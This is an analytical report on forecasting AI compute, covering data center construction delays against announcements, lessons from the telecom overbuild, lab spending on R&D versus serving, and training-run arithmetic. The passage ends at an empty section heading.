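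Reports about Colossus 2 show how loosely people use the word "operating". Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cited a SemiAnalysis report that 200 MW was already operating six months after xAI bought the site in March 2025, and that a gigawatt was possible about three months later. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, images from September 8 showed enough cooling for 200 MW, but the gas turbines were not fully connected. Epoch AI dates the first 239 MW of IT power to October. The site had 490 MW by April 2026 and 946 MW by June.

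xAI also isn't the only company using those chips. Anthropic began renting capacity there in June, and Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips, according to SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026). That is about a quarter of the roughly 440,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates the site had by then. The promise of a gigawatt was a fairly good guide to what would exist in Memphis and a much worse one to what xAI would have for its own models.

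Similarly, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand the Abilene campus to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site.

Forecasts based on satellite images can also be too optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. The next table compares those dates with Epoch's later estimates, converted to facility power using Epoch's default peak PUEs.

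| Site | Predicted date for 1 GW | Estimated outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | About 0.8 GW at the end of November | At least 8 months |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | About 0.8 GW at the end of November | At least 6 months |
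| Abilene (Oracle, OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |

None of the five sites was early, and the median delay was four months, even though all were already under construction and most of the dates were less than seven months away. Epoch AI had called the Microsoft site borderline and may since have lowered its estimate of the site's size, so construction delays may not explain all of that miss. Forecasters can correct for this by adding about four months to similar forecasts, though five sites are too few for a precise estimate.

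### How long construction takes

Goldman Sachs estimates that construction typically takes 18 to 24 months once a developer has its permits, and that heavy spending could cut this to as little as a year. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to go from buying the land to delivering the data center. The three largest AI sites have moved faster than that, although their first buildings opened long before the sites reached a gigawatt.

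| Site | Land clearing began | Time to first operation | Time to 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 months | 16 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 months | 25 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 16 months | About 29 months |

Colossus 2 had a head start because xAI began with an existing warehouse. The other two projects in the table are better comparisons for a new campus on empty land. A developer that announces it will complete a gigawatt on such a site within 12 months would have to build it in less than half the time of either project.

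Land clearing is a useful early signal of whether a project will finish on time. SynMax found that at half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025, developers had cleared the land by June 2024, about 18 months earlier. In June 2026, developers had not cleared the land at many of the projects due in the last quarter of 2027, so forecasters should expect many of these to slip into 2028.

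### The trend in the largest site

The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The largest site in September 2024 was xAI's Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, followed later by sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Colossus 2 has been the largest since June 2026 and had about 1.48 million H100-equivalents by the end of November, when it also ranked first by IT power, ahead of New Carlisle.

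The record for IT power has grown more slowly than the record for computing capacity, doubling every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More efficient chips explain the difference. At these rates, the computing capacity per gigawatt at the largest sites rises by about 40% a year.

The compute trend is based on only ten data points from a few sites, each an uncertain estimate. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every 5 to 10 months.

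One way to compare the trend with announcements is to extend it from only the records up to October 2025. The record grew 3.2-fold a year, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 370,000 at Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta in October 2025. The table compares this extended trend with forecasts for Colossus 2 that relied partly on xAI's plans. Both gigawatt forecasts are converted to H100-equivalents using the site's actual chips.

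| Date | Trend from earlier records | Forecast for Colossus 2 | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | 0.48 million | 0.8–1.2 million (1 GW, as SemiAnalysis thought possible) | 0.47 million |
| End of February 2026 | 0.57 million | 0.8 million (1 GW of facility power, from Epoch AI) | 0.49 million |
| End of November 2026 | 1.39 million | 1.4 million (Epoch AI's figure for 2026) | 1.48 million |

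The trend was clearly more accurate for the first two dates. By November, both methods were within about 6% of the actual record, because Colossus 2 had caught up with its plan. So the announced sizes were quite reliable in this case, and most of the error was in the timing. The trend also has errors, because the record rises in jumps. In mid-June, when Colossus 2 expanded, the trend was 27% too low.

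This comparison covers one site during a boom, and Epoch AI estimated some of the earlier records with hindsight. The trend also can't show which company will own the next record site, who will use it or whether a particular deal will go ahead. It is most useful for checking claims about the largest site. If an announcement implies that a data center will be several times larger than the trend implies within a year, the date is probably wrong.

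For 2027, construction evidence is the better guide. Epoch AI projects about 1.8 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 in early 2027 and expects no data center to be meaningfully larger until the second half of the year. Another doubling of the record by the end of June would require a site with about 3 million, which would already be visible. Growth should return to the range of the earlier trend around the end of 2027, with 3.5 million at a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion.

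Those dates may slip too. In June, Epoch AI expected the Cedar Rapids campus to have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026. At the end of that month, it was not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 769,000.

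## What the telecom and dot-com overbuilds show

The delivery records for AI data centers all come from a boom, so they can't show what happens to announced projects when investors stop funding them. The US telecom industry, by contrast, went through both a boom and a crash between 1996 and 2003. Carriers announced enormous fiber-optic networks, borrowed heavily to build them and filled only a small part of them with traffic. Many then went bankrupt.

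### From boom to bankruptcy

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local US phone markets to competition just as web use was starting to grow rapidly. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the start of the boom to 1997 and the bust to 2000. They argue that changes in technology and regulation made market forecasts highly uncertain and, as it turned out, highly inaccurate.

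Carriers did build a lot of fiber. Qwest completed a US network of about 18,500 miles in 1999, and Level 3 finished one of about 16,000 miles around the end of 2000. According to the Los Angeles Business Journal, Global Crossing ran up $12.4 billion in debt building a 100,000-mile network, which works out to $124,000 per mile. Charles Gerena, writing for the Richmond Fed, quoted a consultant who remembered that every major street in Washington, D.C., seemed to have a trench in it, with each company laying fiber next to what another had put down the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

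The money came from bond investors, banks, shareholders and equipment suppliers. Dot-com startups were important customers for network capacity and data center space, and many also depended on investors' money. Exodus Communications, which ran data centers for internet companies, filed for bankruptcy in September 2001. Global Crossing followed in January 2002. WorldCom, which owned one of the main internet networks, filed that July in what was then the largest US bankruptcy.

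### The traffic that was supposed to fill the fiber

Carriers and investors justified much of the construction with a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. The claim is associated with UUNet, WorldCom's internet business. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T Labs, found that traffic was doubling about once a year. He noted that even serious observers repeated the higher figure. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999.

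The table compares Odlyzko's estimates of traffic on US internet backbones, the main long-distance links, with the traffic the claim would imply, starting from his 1996 figure.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
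| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Anyone who had relied on the claim since 1996 would have overestimated traffic at the end of 2000 by a factor of more than 1,000. The ranges are wide because the statistics were incomplete, but no plausible correction would eliminate an error that large.

The claim had once been roughly true. Traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996 combined, or doubled every three or four months. Growth then returned to about 100% a year, but people went on quoting the old rate. In March 2000 the chairman of LINX, a London exchange where internet networks connect to each other, said that its traffic doubled about every 100 days, but LINX's own statistics for the previous year showed that doubling took more than 200 days.

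Odlyzko later asked network engineers what they had believed at the time, and their replies showed that people in the industry had seen the same events very differently. Carriers mostly kept their traffic figures private, so few outsiders could check.

AI demand is easier to check because the cloud companies and Anthropic publish their revenue, but a short burst of growth can still mislead. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, a pace of nearly 50-fold a year. Although the revenue was real, planning data centers around that growth rate would repeat the telecom industry's mistake.

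### Loans from Lucent, Nortel and Cisco

The new carriers needed switches, routers and optical equipment before they had many customers. Equipment makers lent the carriers money to buy the makers' own products, then reported the sales as revenue. If a carrier failed, its supplier was left with a bad loan and a claim on used equipment, often while other failed carriers were selling the same equipment.

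| Supplier | Financing promised to customers around 2000 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent | $8.1 billion | Set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in fiscal 2001 and 2002 |
| Nortel | More than $3 billion | Lost $27.3 billion in 2001, largely from writing down companies it had bought |
| Cisco | About $2.4 billion | Wrote off about $2.2 billion of excess inventory in 2001 |

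In the last column, only Lucent's figure mainly reflects customers who didn't pay. Nortel and Cisco badly misjudged future sales, and this cost them more than their loans to customers did. The promised amounts overstate what the suppliers had at risk at any one time, because customers had borrowed only part of the money.

A supplier's loan can distort a customer's orders, as it did at Winstar, a carrier that offered businesses wireless connections. Lucent agreed in 1998 to provide up to $2 billion of financing. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, after Lucent refused to advance more money. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report the revenue sooner. Those sales reflected Lucent's need to meet its revenue targets rather than demand for Winstar's network.

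Nvidia's support for its customers is at least as large, relative to sales, as Lucent's was. Lucent's $8.1 billion was about a quarter of its annual revenue. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee and its promises to buy unsold capacity total up to $141 billion, or about 30% of a year's revenue at the October 2026 rate. However, Nvidia would pay only if its customers got into trouble.

Nvidia can also absorb losses much better than Lucent could. Lucent's operations generated little or no cash in its last boom years, while Nvidia's generated $24 billion in the July 2026 quarter. *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study of ten large US technology companies found chipmakers were funding their expansion internally. Nvidia is therefore more likely than Lucent was to honor its promises in a downturn, but its finances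 are a much weaker guide to whether its customers will survive one.

### How Global Crossing and Qwest traded capacity

Some carriers went further and bought capacity from each other. They traded indefeasible rights of use (IRUs), which are irrevocable rights to use a certain fiber strand or amount of capacity for a fixed period. In a typical swap, Qwest would buy 20 years of capacity from Global Crossing, which would buy a similar amount from Qwest, according to Internet News' *Qwest Swaps At Heart of SEC Probe*.

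Suppose two companies each sell the other 20 years of capacity for $100 million. The payments cancel out, so neither company is richer. But if both book the whole sale immediately, each reports $100 million of revenue that quarter, while recording what it bought as a long-term asset. Spreading the sale over the contract would give each only $5 million of revenue a year.

The SEC (2004) alleged that Qwest fraudulently recognized more than $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002, a total that covers other practices as well as swaps. According to the complaint, Qwest turned to selling IRUs when its ordinary business fell short of its targets, and to swaps when demand for IRUs declined. It allegedly used backdated contracts and secret side agreements to justify booking the revenue upfront. Some employees called these one-off deals Qwest's "heroin". Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without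 admitting or denying the allegations.

In a later case, the SEC alleged that a Qwest executive had made the company buy capacity it didn't need so that he could close Qwest's own sales. Qwest had also committed to buy millions of dollars of equipment it never intended to install in its network.

The case against Global Crossing was milder. The SEC found that the company broke reporting rules by leaving out important information about its swaps, and three executives each agreed to pay $100,000, according to the SEC's *Thomas J. Casey, Dan J. Cohrs, and Joseph P. Perrone*. The SEC also found in its order that Global Crossing couldn't pay to connect its own network to the capacity it had bought in the swaps. That capacity existed and had a price in a signed contract, but Global Crossing's customers couldn't use it.

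Today's circular deals differ from swaps because they lead to new hardware. Two carriers could swap fiber that was already in the ground and add nothing to the world's capacity. When Nvidia invests in a customer that buys Nvidia's chips, a factory has to make those chips, and somebody can install them. The deal closest to a swap is Nvidia's rental of its own chips from Lambda, and even those chips are new.

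A forecaster should still check that buyers install what they order. Qwest's suppliers would have recorded its unused equipment as genuine sales, and Nvidia would do the same with chips that a buyer left in a warehouse.

### How much of the fiber was in use

Fiber is "lit" when a carrier has attached equipment that sends light through it, and "dark" until then. The most widely quoted estimates from after the crash put the lit share of US long-distance fiber below 5%. These industry estimates are rough because no public register recorded which strands were carrying traffic.

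The figure overstates how much money the carriers wasted. Most of the cost of a route is digging the trench and securing the right to dig it. Extra strands in the cable are cheap, so a sensible carrier would lay far more than it needed at first. AI companies have no such reason to buy spare chips, because each chip in a data center costs about the same.

Better technology added to the glut. Engineers learned to send many colors of light down one strand, each carrying its own data, so the capacity of the installed fiber grew faster than traffic. Without that improvement, traffic doubling every year would have taken a network from 5% lit to full in a little over four years, but much of the fiber stayed dark for far longer. More efficient AI models or chips could similarly leave data centers underused if demand failed to keep up.

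The announcements were still fairly useful to anyone forecasting physical capacity in 1999. The large carriers laid most of their main routes before their funding ran out, and the networks usually outlasted the companies that built them. Global Crossing's network, for example, kept carrying traffic after Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of the company out of bankruptcy for $250 million. That price valued the whole company at about $407 million, or 3% of the debt it had run up.

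NorthPoint, which sold fast internet connections over phone lines, was an exception. It shut down its network in March 2001, cutting off about 100,000 customers, after AT&T bought its equipment but not its business. Projects that still needed money in 2001 also did much worse than those already built, so announcements became less reliable as the boom ended.

Supplier loans combined with visible construction were reasonable evidence that a network would exist, but the loans were poor evidence that customers would come or that the borrowers would survive. Similarly, supplier financing and visible construction are better evidence that an AI campus will exist than that the company named in its press release will find customers or survive.

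### How far and how fast spending fell

US carriers' capital spending fell by about half between 2000 and 2003, and their suppliers' sales fell further. Lucent's revenue dropped from about $28.9 billion in fiscal 2000 to $8.5 billion in fiscal 2003, a fall of 71%, and Nortel's fell by nearly two-thirds in two years. Cisco's revenue fell most suddenly, dropping 30% in one quarter in early 2001. Customers can stop ordering equipment within weeks, but a carrier that has started digging a route usually tries to finish it.

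Traffic kept growing throughout. Odlyzko wrote in 2003 that it had nearly doubled every year since 1997 and was still growing almost as fast. This growth did not protect the industry, because carriers had built and borrowed for much faster growth. Labs' revenue could likewise keep rising while spending on new data centers collapsed.

A similar fall would greatly change a compute forecast. On the path used earlier to estimate likely chip output, the capacity chipmakers add each year grows by about 22% a year between 2026 and 2028. Three years of growth at that rate would add 4.5 times the starting year's output. If output instead fell in a straight line to half its starting level over three years, the total added would be only 2.0 times the starting year's output. A forecaster who ignored the possibility of a crash would have predicted more than twice as much new capacity as the industry delivered.

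The example assumes that output falls as much as spending. In a real slump, chip prices would probably fall too, so each dollar would buy more compute. Owners would also keep running the chips they had already installed as long as the income covered electricity and other running costs, because they would have already paid for most of the hardware.

### Who is paying this time

The largest AI builders are much richer than the telecom startups were. In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Federal Reserve wrote that the pace of investment could soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom cycle, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. But it added that until 2026, strong cash flows had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow, an important difference also reported in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

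That advantage is shrinking. Epoch AI found that hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in late 2026 if trends continued. Other estimates differ slightly, depending on the companies and dates they cover.

| Source | Capital spending compared with operating cash flow |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI | On trend to exceed it in late 2026 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | Projected to exceed it in 2026 for the first time, at five companies |
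| Arete Research, an equity research firm | Projected to take nearly all of it in 2026 |
| St. Louis Fed | Nearly equal to it at data center builders by early 2026 |

*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports the Arete projection. Whether capex ends the year slightly above or below 100% of operating cash flow, hyperscalers can fund roughly their current level of spending themselves but need outside money to increase it much further, unless their cash flow grows too.

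A credit freeze would probably have a different effect than it did in 2001. Telecom startups with few customers had to stop building when they could no longer borrow. Microsoft or Alphabet could keep building at a slower pace, although it would have less left for dividends and debt payments. Neoclouds and AI labs are closer to the telecom startups' position, so a freeze would probably first hurt the plans that depend on them, including some of the largest announced. Hyperscalers would be somewhat exposed too, because much of their AI revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

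Lichtenberg reported from the Fed's data that by October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6%. With so much borrowing concentrated in one industry, lenders who want to limit their risk may have to turn some projects away even if they think AI will succeed.

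The Fed also found that the largest US bank holding companies had close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies involved. This overstates their AI lending, since it includes utilities and large technology firms that borrow for many purposes. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold most of the riskier debt. In the Fed's autumn survey, 87% of 23 market contacts named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring. Lenders this nervous could reduce lending quickly after unexpected bad news, but the survey is too small to show how likely that is.

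### Full data centers and short-lived chips

AI data centers do not yet have an equivalent of the telecom overbuild's dark fiber. Vacancy in the main US data center markets is 1.4%, so companies have leased nearly everything available. This is strong evidence against a glut today but weaker evidence about 2028, when many of the announced sites should open, because the vacancy rate covers only existing space.

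Low vacancy also doesn't prove that customers are using the space. A tenant pays rent from the start of its lease even if its chips arrive six months later, and some tenants depend on investors to pay that rent. Exodus had paying tenants too, until the dot-coms ran out of money. A forecaster watching for a glut should therefore also track the hourly price of renting a chip, which can fall while every building still has a tenant.

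Fiber can last for decades, so a carrier's new owner could leave it unused until demand arrived, but AI chips lose most of their advantage within a few years. If compute per gigawatt keeps rising by 40% a year, a gigawatt of new chips will provide almost four times as much compute as a gigawatt of chips that have sat idle for four years.

The buildings and power infrastructure last much longer than the chips and could serve a new owner, as the fiber did. But computing equipment makes up most of a campus's cost, and investors have only a few years to earn that money back. A demand shortfall that fiber owners could have waited out would therefore hurt chip owners much more.

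Short chip lifetimes matter less at first for the world's total stock of compute. If the stock of AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old, and less than 1% is more than four years old. Even if companies stopped buying chips entirely, aging would take several years to remove much capacity. A crash would slow the growth of training compute long before it made the total shrink, and cheap secondhand capacity might help the labs that survived.

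### What one episode can support

The telecom overbuild shows that spending on a new technology can fall by half within three years while its use keeps growing quickly, and that a network can stay in use after the company that built it fails. A forecaster should therefore include a crash among the possible futures and estimate the world's compute separately from each company's. One example is enough to support these conclusions because they are only about what can happen.

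The telecom crash is weak evidence about how often investment booms end in a crash. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every possible crash rate, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. After seeing one boom that crashed, the forecaster's average estimate would be 67%, but the 95% range would still run from 16% to 99%. This calculation also treats telecom as a randomly chosen boom, but people usually choose it because it crashed, so the 67% is probably too high.

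The size of the fall is no more certain. The telecom fall of about half over three years is a useful scenario for testing a forecast, but a single case can't provide a range. The fraction of fiber that was lit is an even poorer guide to how many chips would sit idle, because the economics of laying spare strands are so different from those of buying spare chips.

Railways would be a good addition to the sample. During Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s, Parliament authorized thousands of miles of new lines, and companies built about two-thirds of them. That conversion rate is rough, and it applies to acts of Parliament, which were much firmer commitments than letters of intent and closer to approved grid connections. US railroads went through several rounds of heavy borrowing and bankruptcy in the late 19th century, but trains kept running on much of the track.

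US electrification would also be a useful comparison, especially the 1920s, when utility holding companies took on heavy debt and later collapsed, though their power plants stayed in use. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that AI investment will average 3.63% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecom booms. But his figure assumes that developers complete 183 GW in the US by 2032, so he is comparing planned spending on AI with actual spending in the earlier booms.

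A larger sample should also include booms that did not end in a crash, such as the growth of cloud computing in the 2010s, when the hyperscalers built data centers for years. For each boom, the most useful records would be how much capacity companies announced, how much they had built five years later, and how much of that built capacity customers were using.

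## How much of the installed capacity becomes training compute

A fully occupied data center may do very little training. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only around $500 million of it paid for the final training runs of the models it released. A forecaster who knows how many chips a lab will have still needs to estimate how many will be used to train a single model, for how long and at what speed.

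### What a lab's chips do

The final training run produces the version of a model that a company releases. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Post-training follows and increasingly consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating these attempts, so it resembles serving a model to customers, and the chips achieve a smaller fraction of their peak speed than in pretraining.

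Before the final run, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, rerun failed jobs and train models that are never released. They also use existing models to generate synthetic training data for later ones. The lab's remaining chips run finished models for users.

Outsiders can't separate these uses precisely. OpenAI's financial documents distinguish "training" from "research", but nobody outside the company knows how it defines the two, so Epoch AI combines them as R&D. Reinforcement learning could also belong to either a final run or an experiment.

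### R&D and serving customers

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion and that, by estimate, less than a third of it went to serving customers.

| Lab and period | R&D | Serving customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
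| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | Documents for investors, including projections for the last quarter |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Reported spending |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | Reported training costs and gross margin |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | IPO filing |

The 2024 and 2025 rows cover past years and are less certain. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI had to guess that the company was spreading its research costs over two years. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI took a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue and treated the other 60% as the cost of running models, though some of that money probably paid for other things.

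R&D's share fell at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025 and appears to have risen at Anthropic since 2025, so forecasters have no common trend to extend. The filing's split may also already be out of date. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than it spent on compute in the entire first half.

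OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its models for unsafe behavior takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, according to The Rundown AI.

### How little goes to final runs

To estimate what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, Epoch AI added up the cost of the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year. It estimated that the final run for GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives around $400 million, which is most of the total for all the models.

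In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose IPO documents had disclosed R&D compute spending. They estimated the operations used to train each model, converted these into rental costs, and compared the total with R&D spending from one quarter earlier.

| Lab | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
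|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share might be higher because a lab behind the leaders can copy what works and skip some experiments, but Z.ai is also behind and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model. Without that model, it would fall to about 12%.

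These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because engineers keep the chips busier during them than during experiments. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 30% of peak speed and its other R&D 15%, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have bought about 18% of the operations.

A yearly average also understates how much of a lab's fleet can work on one model at a time. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents in the middle of 2024, when it was probably training GPT-4.5. That run would have occupied a fifth to a half of the fleet, even though final runs took only about 7% of the year's compute budget. A forecast of the largest run needs the share of the fleet used during the run rather than the yearly average.

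More R&D compute doesn't guarantee a larger final run, either. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though it projected that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch thought OpenAI had probably chosen to release GPT-5 sooner rather than spend more time and compute on post-training.

The shares could change if AI systems take over more of the research. In the compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected a leading lab in 2027 to use about 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% each for synthetic data, training runs and outside customers, and the rest to run the AI systems doing the research. The forecast dates from April 2025 and assumes very rapid automation.

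### The formula for one run

The compute of a training run is:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve on the calculations training needs. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Dean assumes 40%. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, so estimates for models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning are especially rough.

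Take 1 GW of facility power, filled with GB200s at a peak PUE of 1.4, and use all of it for one run:

1. The site's 342,000 chips have a combined peak speed of 1.7 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second.
2. At 30% utilization, the site performs 5.1 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second.
3. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is about eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. If only a fifth of the site is free for training, the result is 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1.6 times Grok 4's training compute.

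| Utilization | Whole site for 90 days | Half the site | A fifth of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 8.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 5.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

A gigawatt could therefore produce a run slightly smaller than Grok 4's or one more than ten times as large. Training in a 16-bit format instead of an 8-bit one would halve every figure in the table, because the chips perform 16-bit operations at half the speed. The lab could make up for having only a fifth of the site by training for 15 months, but by then better chips and methods would probably have made the model out of date.

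Spending offers another way to estimate the same quantity. OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025. If 10% of that went to final runs at $2 per H100-equivalent hour, it paid for 400 million hours. At 30% utilization, they yield about 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP across all of the year's final runs. The 10% is a guess based on 2024.

### Why one run may not use every site

Chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly. Usually, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different examples. After each step, the groups have to combine their corrections to the model before any of them can start the next. Chips within a group exchange data many times during each step, so engineers keep each group inside one site.

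Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each correction takes two bytes. A group then has to send about 2 terabytes after every step, which takes 16 seconds over a link between two campuses that carries 1 terabit per second. If the calculations for a step also take 16 seconds and the chips have to wait for the transfer, they are idle half the time. With a link ten times faster, they are idle about 9% of the time.

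Labs have trained across several sites despite these delays. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across multiple data centers, according to its 2023 technical report. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had done the same with GPT-4.5. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated fiber network linking its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so they could work on the same training job. The two sites together have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's mid-2026 estimates.

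Another approach is to combine the corrections less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method in which each group trains on its own for hundreds of steps between exchanges. It reduced communication about 500-fold with little loss of quality, but the researchers tested it on small language models. Outsiders don't know how well labs can do this with their largest models.

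If a training run has to stay on one site, some labs lose the use of much more compute than others. The next table compares each lab's total compute at the end of 2025 with the compute at the largest site Epoch AI lists for it.

| Lab | Total H100-equivalents | Largest listed site | Site's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000, shared with Microsoft | Up to 21% |
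| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | New Albany, Ohio, 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Colossus 1, 280,000 | 46% |

Google's row understates its position because many of its sites are close together. New Albany and two other sites near Columbus, Ohio, together had about 440,000 H100-equivalents, or 28% of DeepMind's total. Epoch AI doesn't track every data center, so the list may omit a lab's largest site.

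Ten 1 GW sites may not support as large a training run as one 10 GW site, even though they can serve just as many customers. A deal that covers several campuses is stronger evidence of a very large training run if the developer also plans fast links between them.

### Colossus 1 and other people's chips

The company named in an announcement may not be the one that uses the chips. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, which SpaceX had acquired with xAI. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would get more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month, while xAI would keep running on Colossus 2.

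Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed the terms. SpaceX's IPO prospectus later showed that the rent is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion in total. A forecaster can't safely count the site toward Anthropic's compute for all three years because of the 90-day notice clause.

Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1 at about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement moved almost half of the compute SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025 to Anthropic, a competitor, and added nearly a quarter to what Anthropic had then. Losing this capacity may have had little effect on xAI, which was using only 11% of its compute, according to an internal memo reported by the Miami Herald (2026). If that is the fraction of peak speed, it is only somewhat below the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu consider normal. If it is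 the fraction of chips in use, most of the fleet was idle.

The rental may also have moved compute from training to serving customers. xAI had trained Grok 4 at Colossus 1, but Anthropic said the deal would let it raise the usage limits on its products. Axios quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, compared with the 10-fold the company had planned for. However, Anthropic could have served customers from Colossus 1 and used the chips this freed elsewhere for research.

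Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that a site's current user has always used it. Epoch AI's table of the largest data centers lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user for every date back to August 2024. Anyone who used the table to estimate each lab's 2025 compute would credit Anthropic with chips that xAI was using.

Forecasts for Google and Meta need another adjustment because their AI labs share chips with the rest of each company. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies own roughly a third of the world's AI compute.

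- Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 46% of Google's running AI compute at the end of 2025, with a range of 32% to 67%. Around half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves business users of Gemini but also rents chips to others, including Anthropic.
- Meta's AI lab used about 52% of the AI compute that Meta owned and had running, with a range of 33% to 81%. Much of the rest chose which posts and advertisements people see.

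SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's computing capacity. If that and Epoch AI's 46% were both right, serving Gemini to the public and businesses would take only about 6%, which seems too low. At least one of the estimates is probably wrong, or they measure different things.

### When a lab chooses to wait

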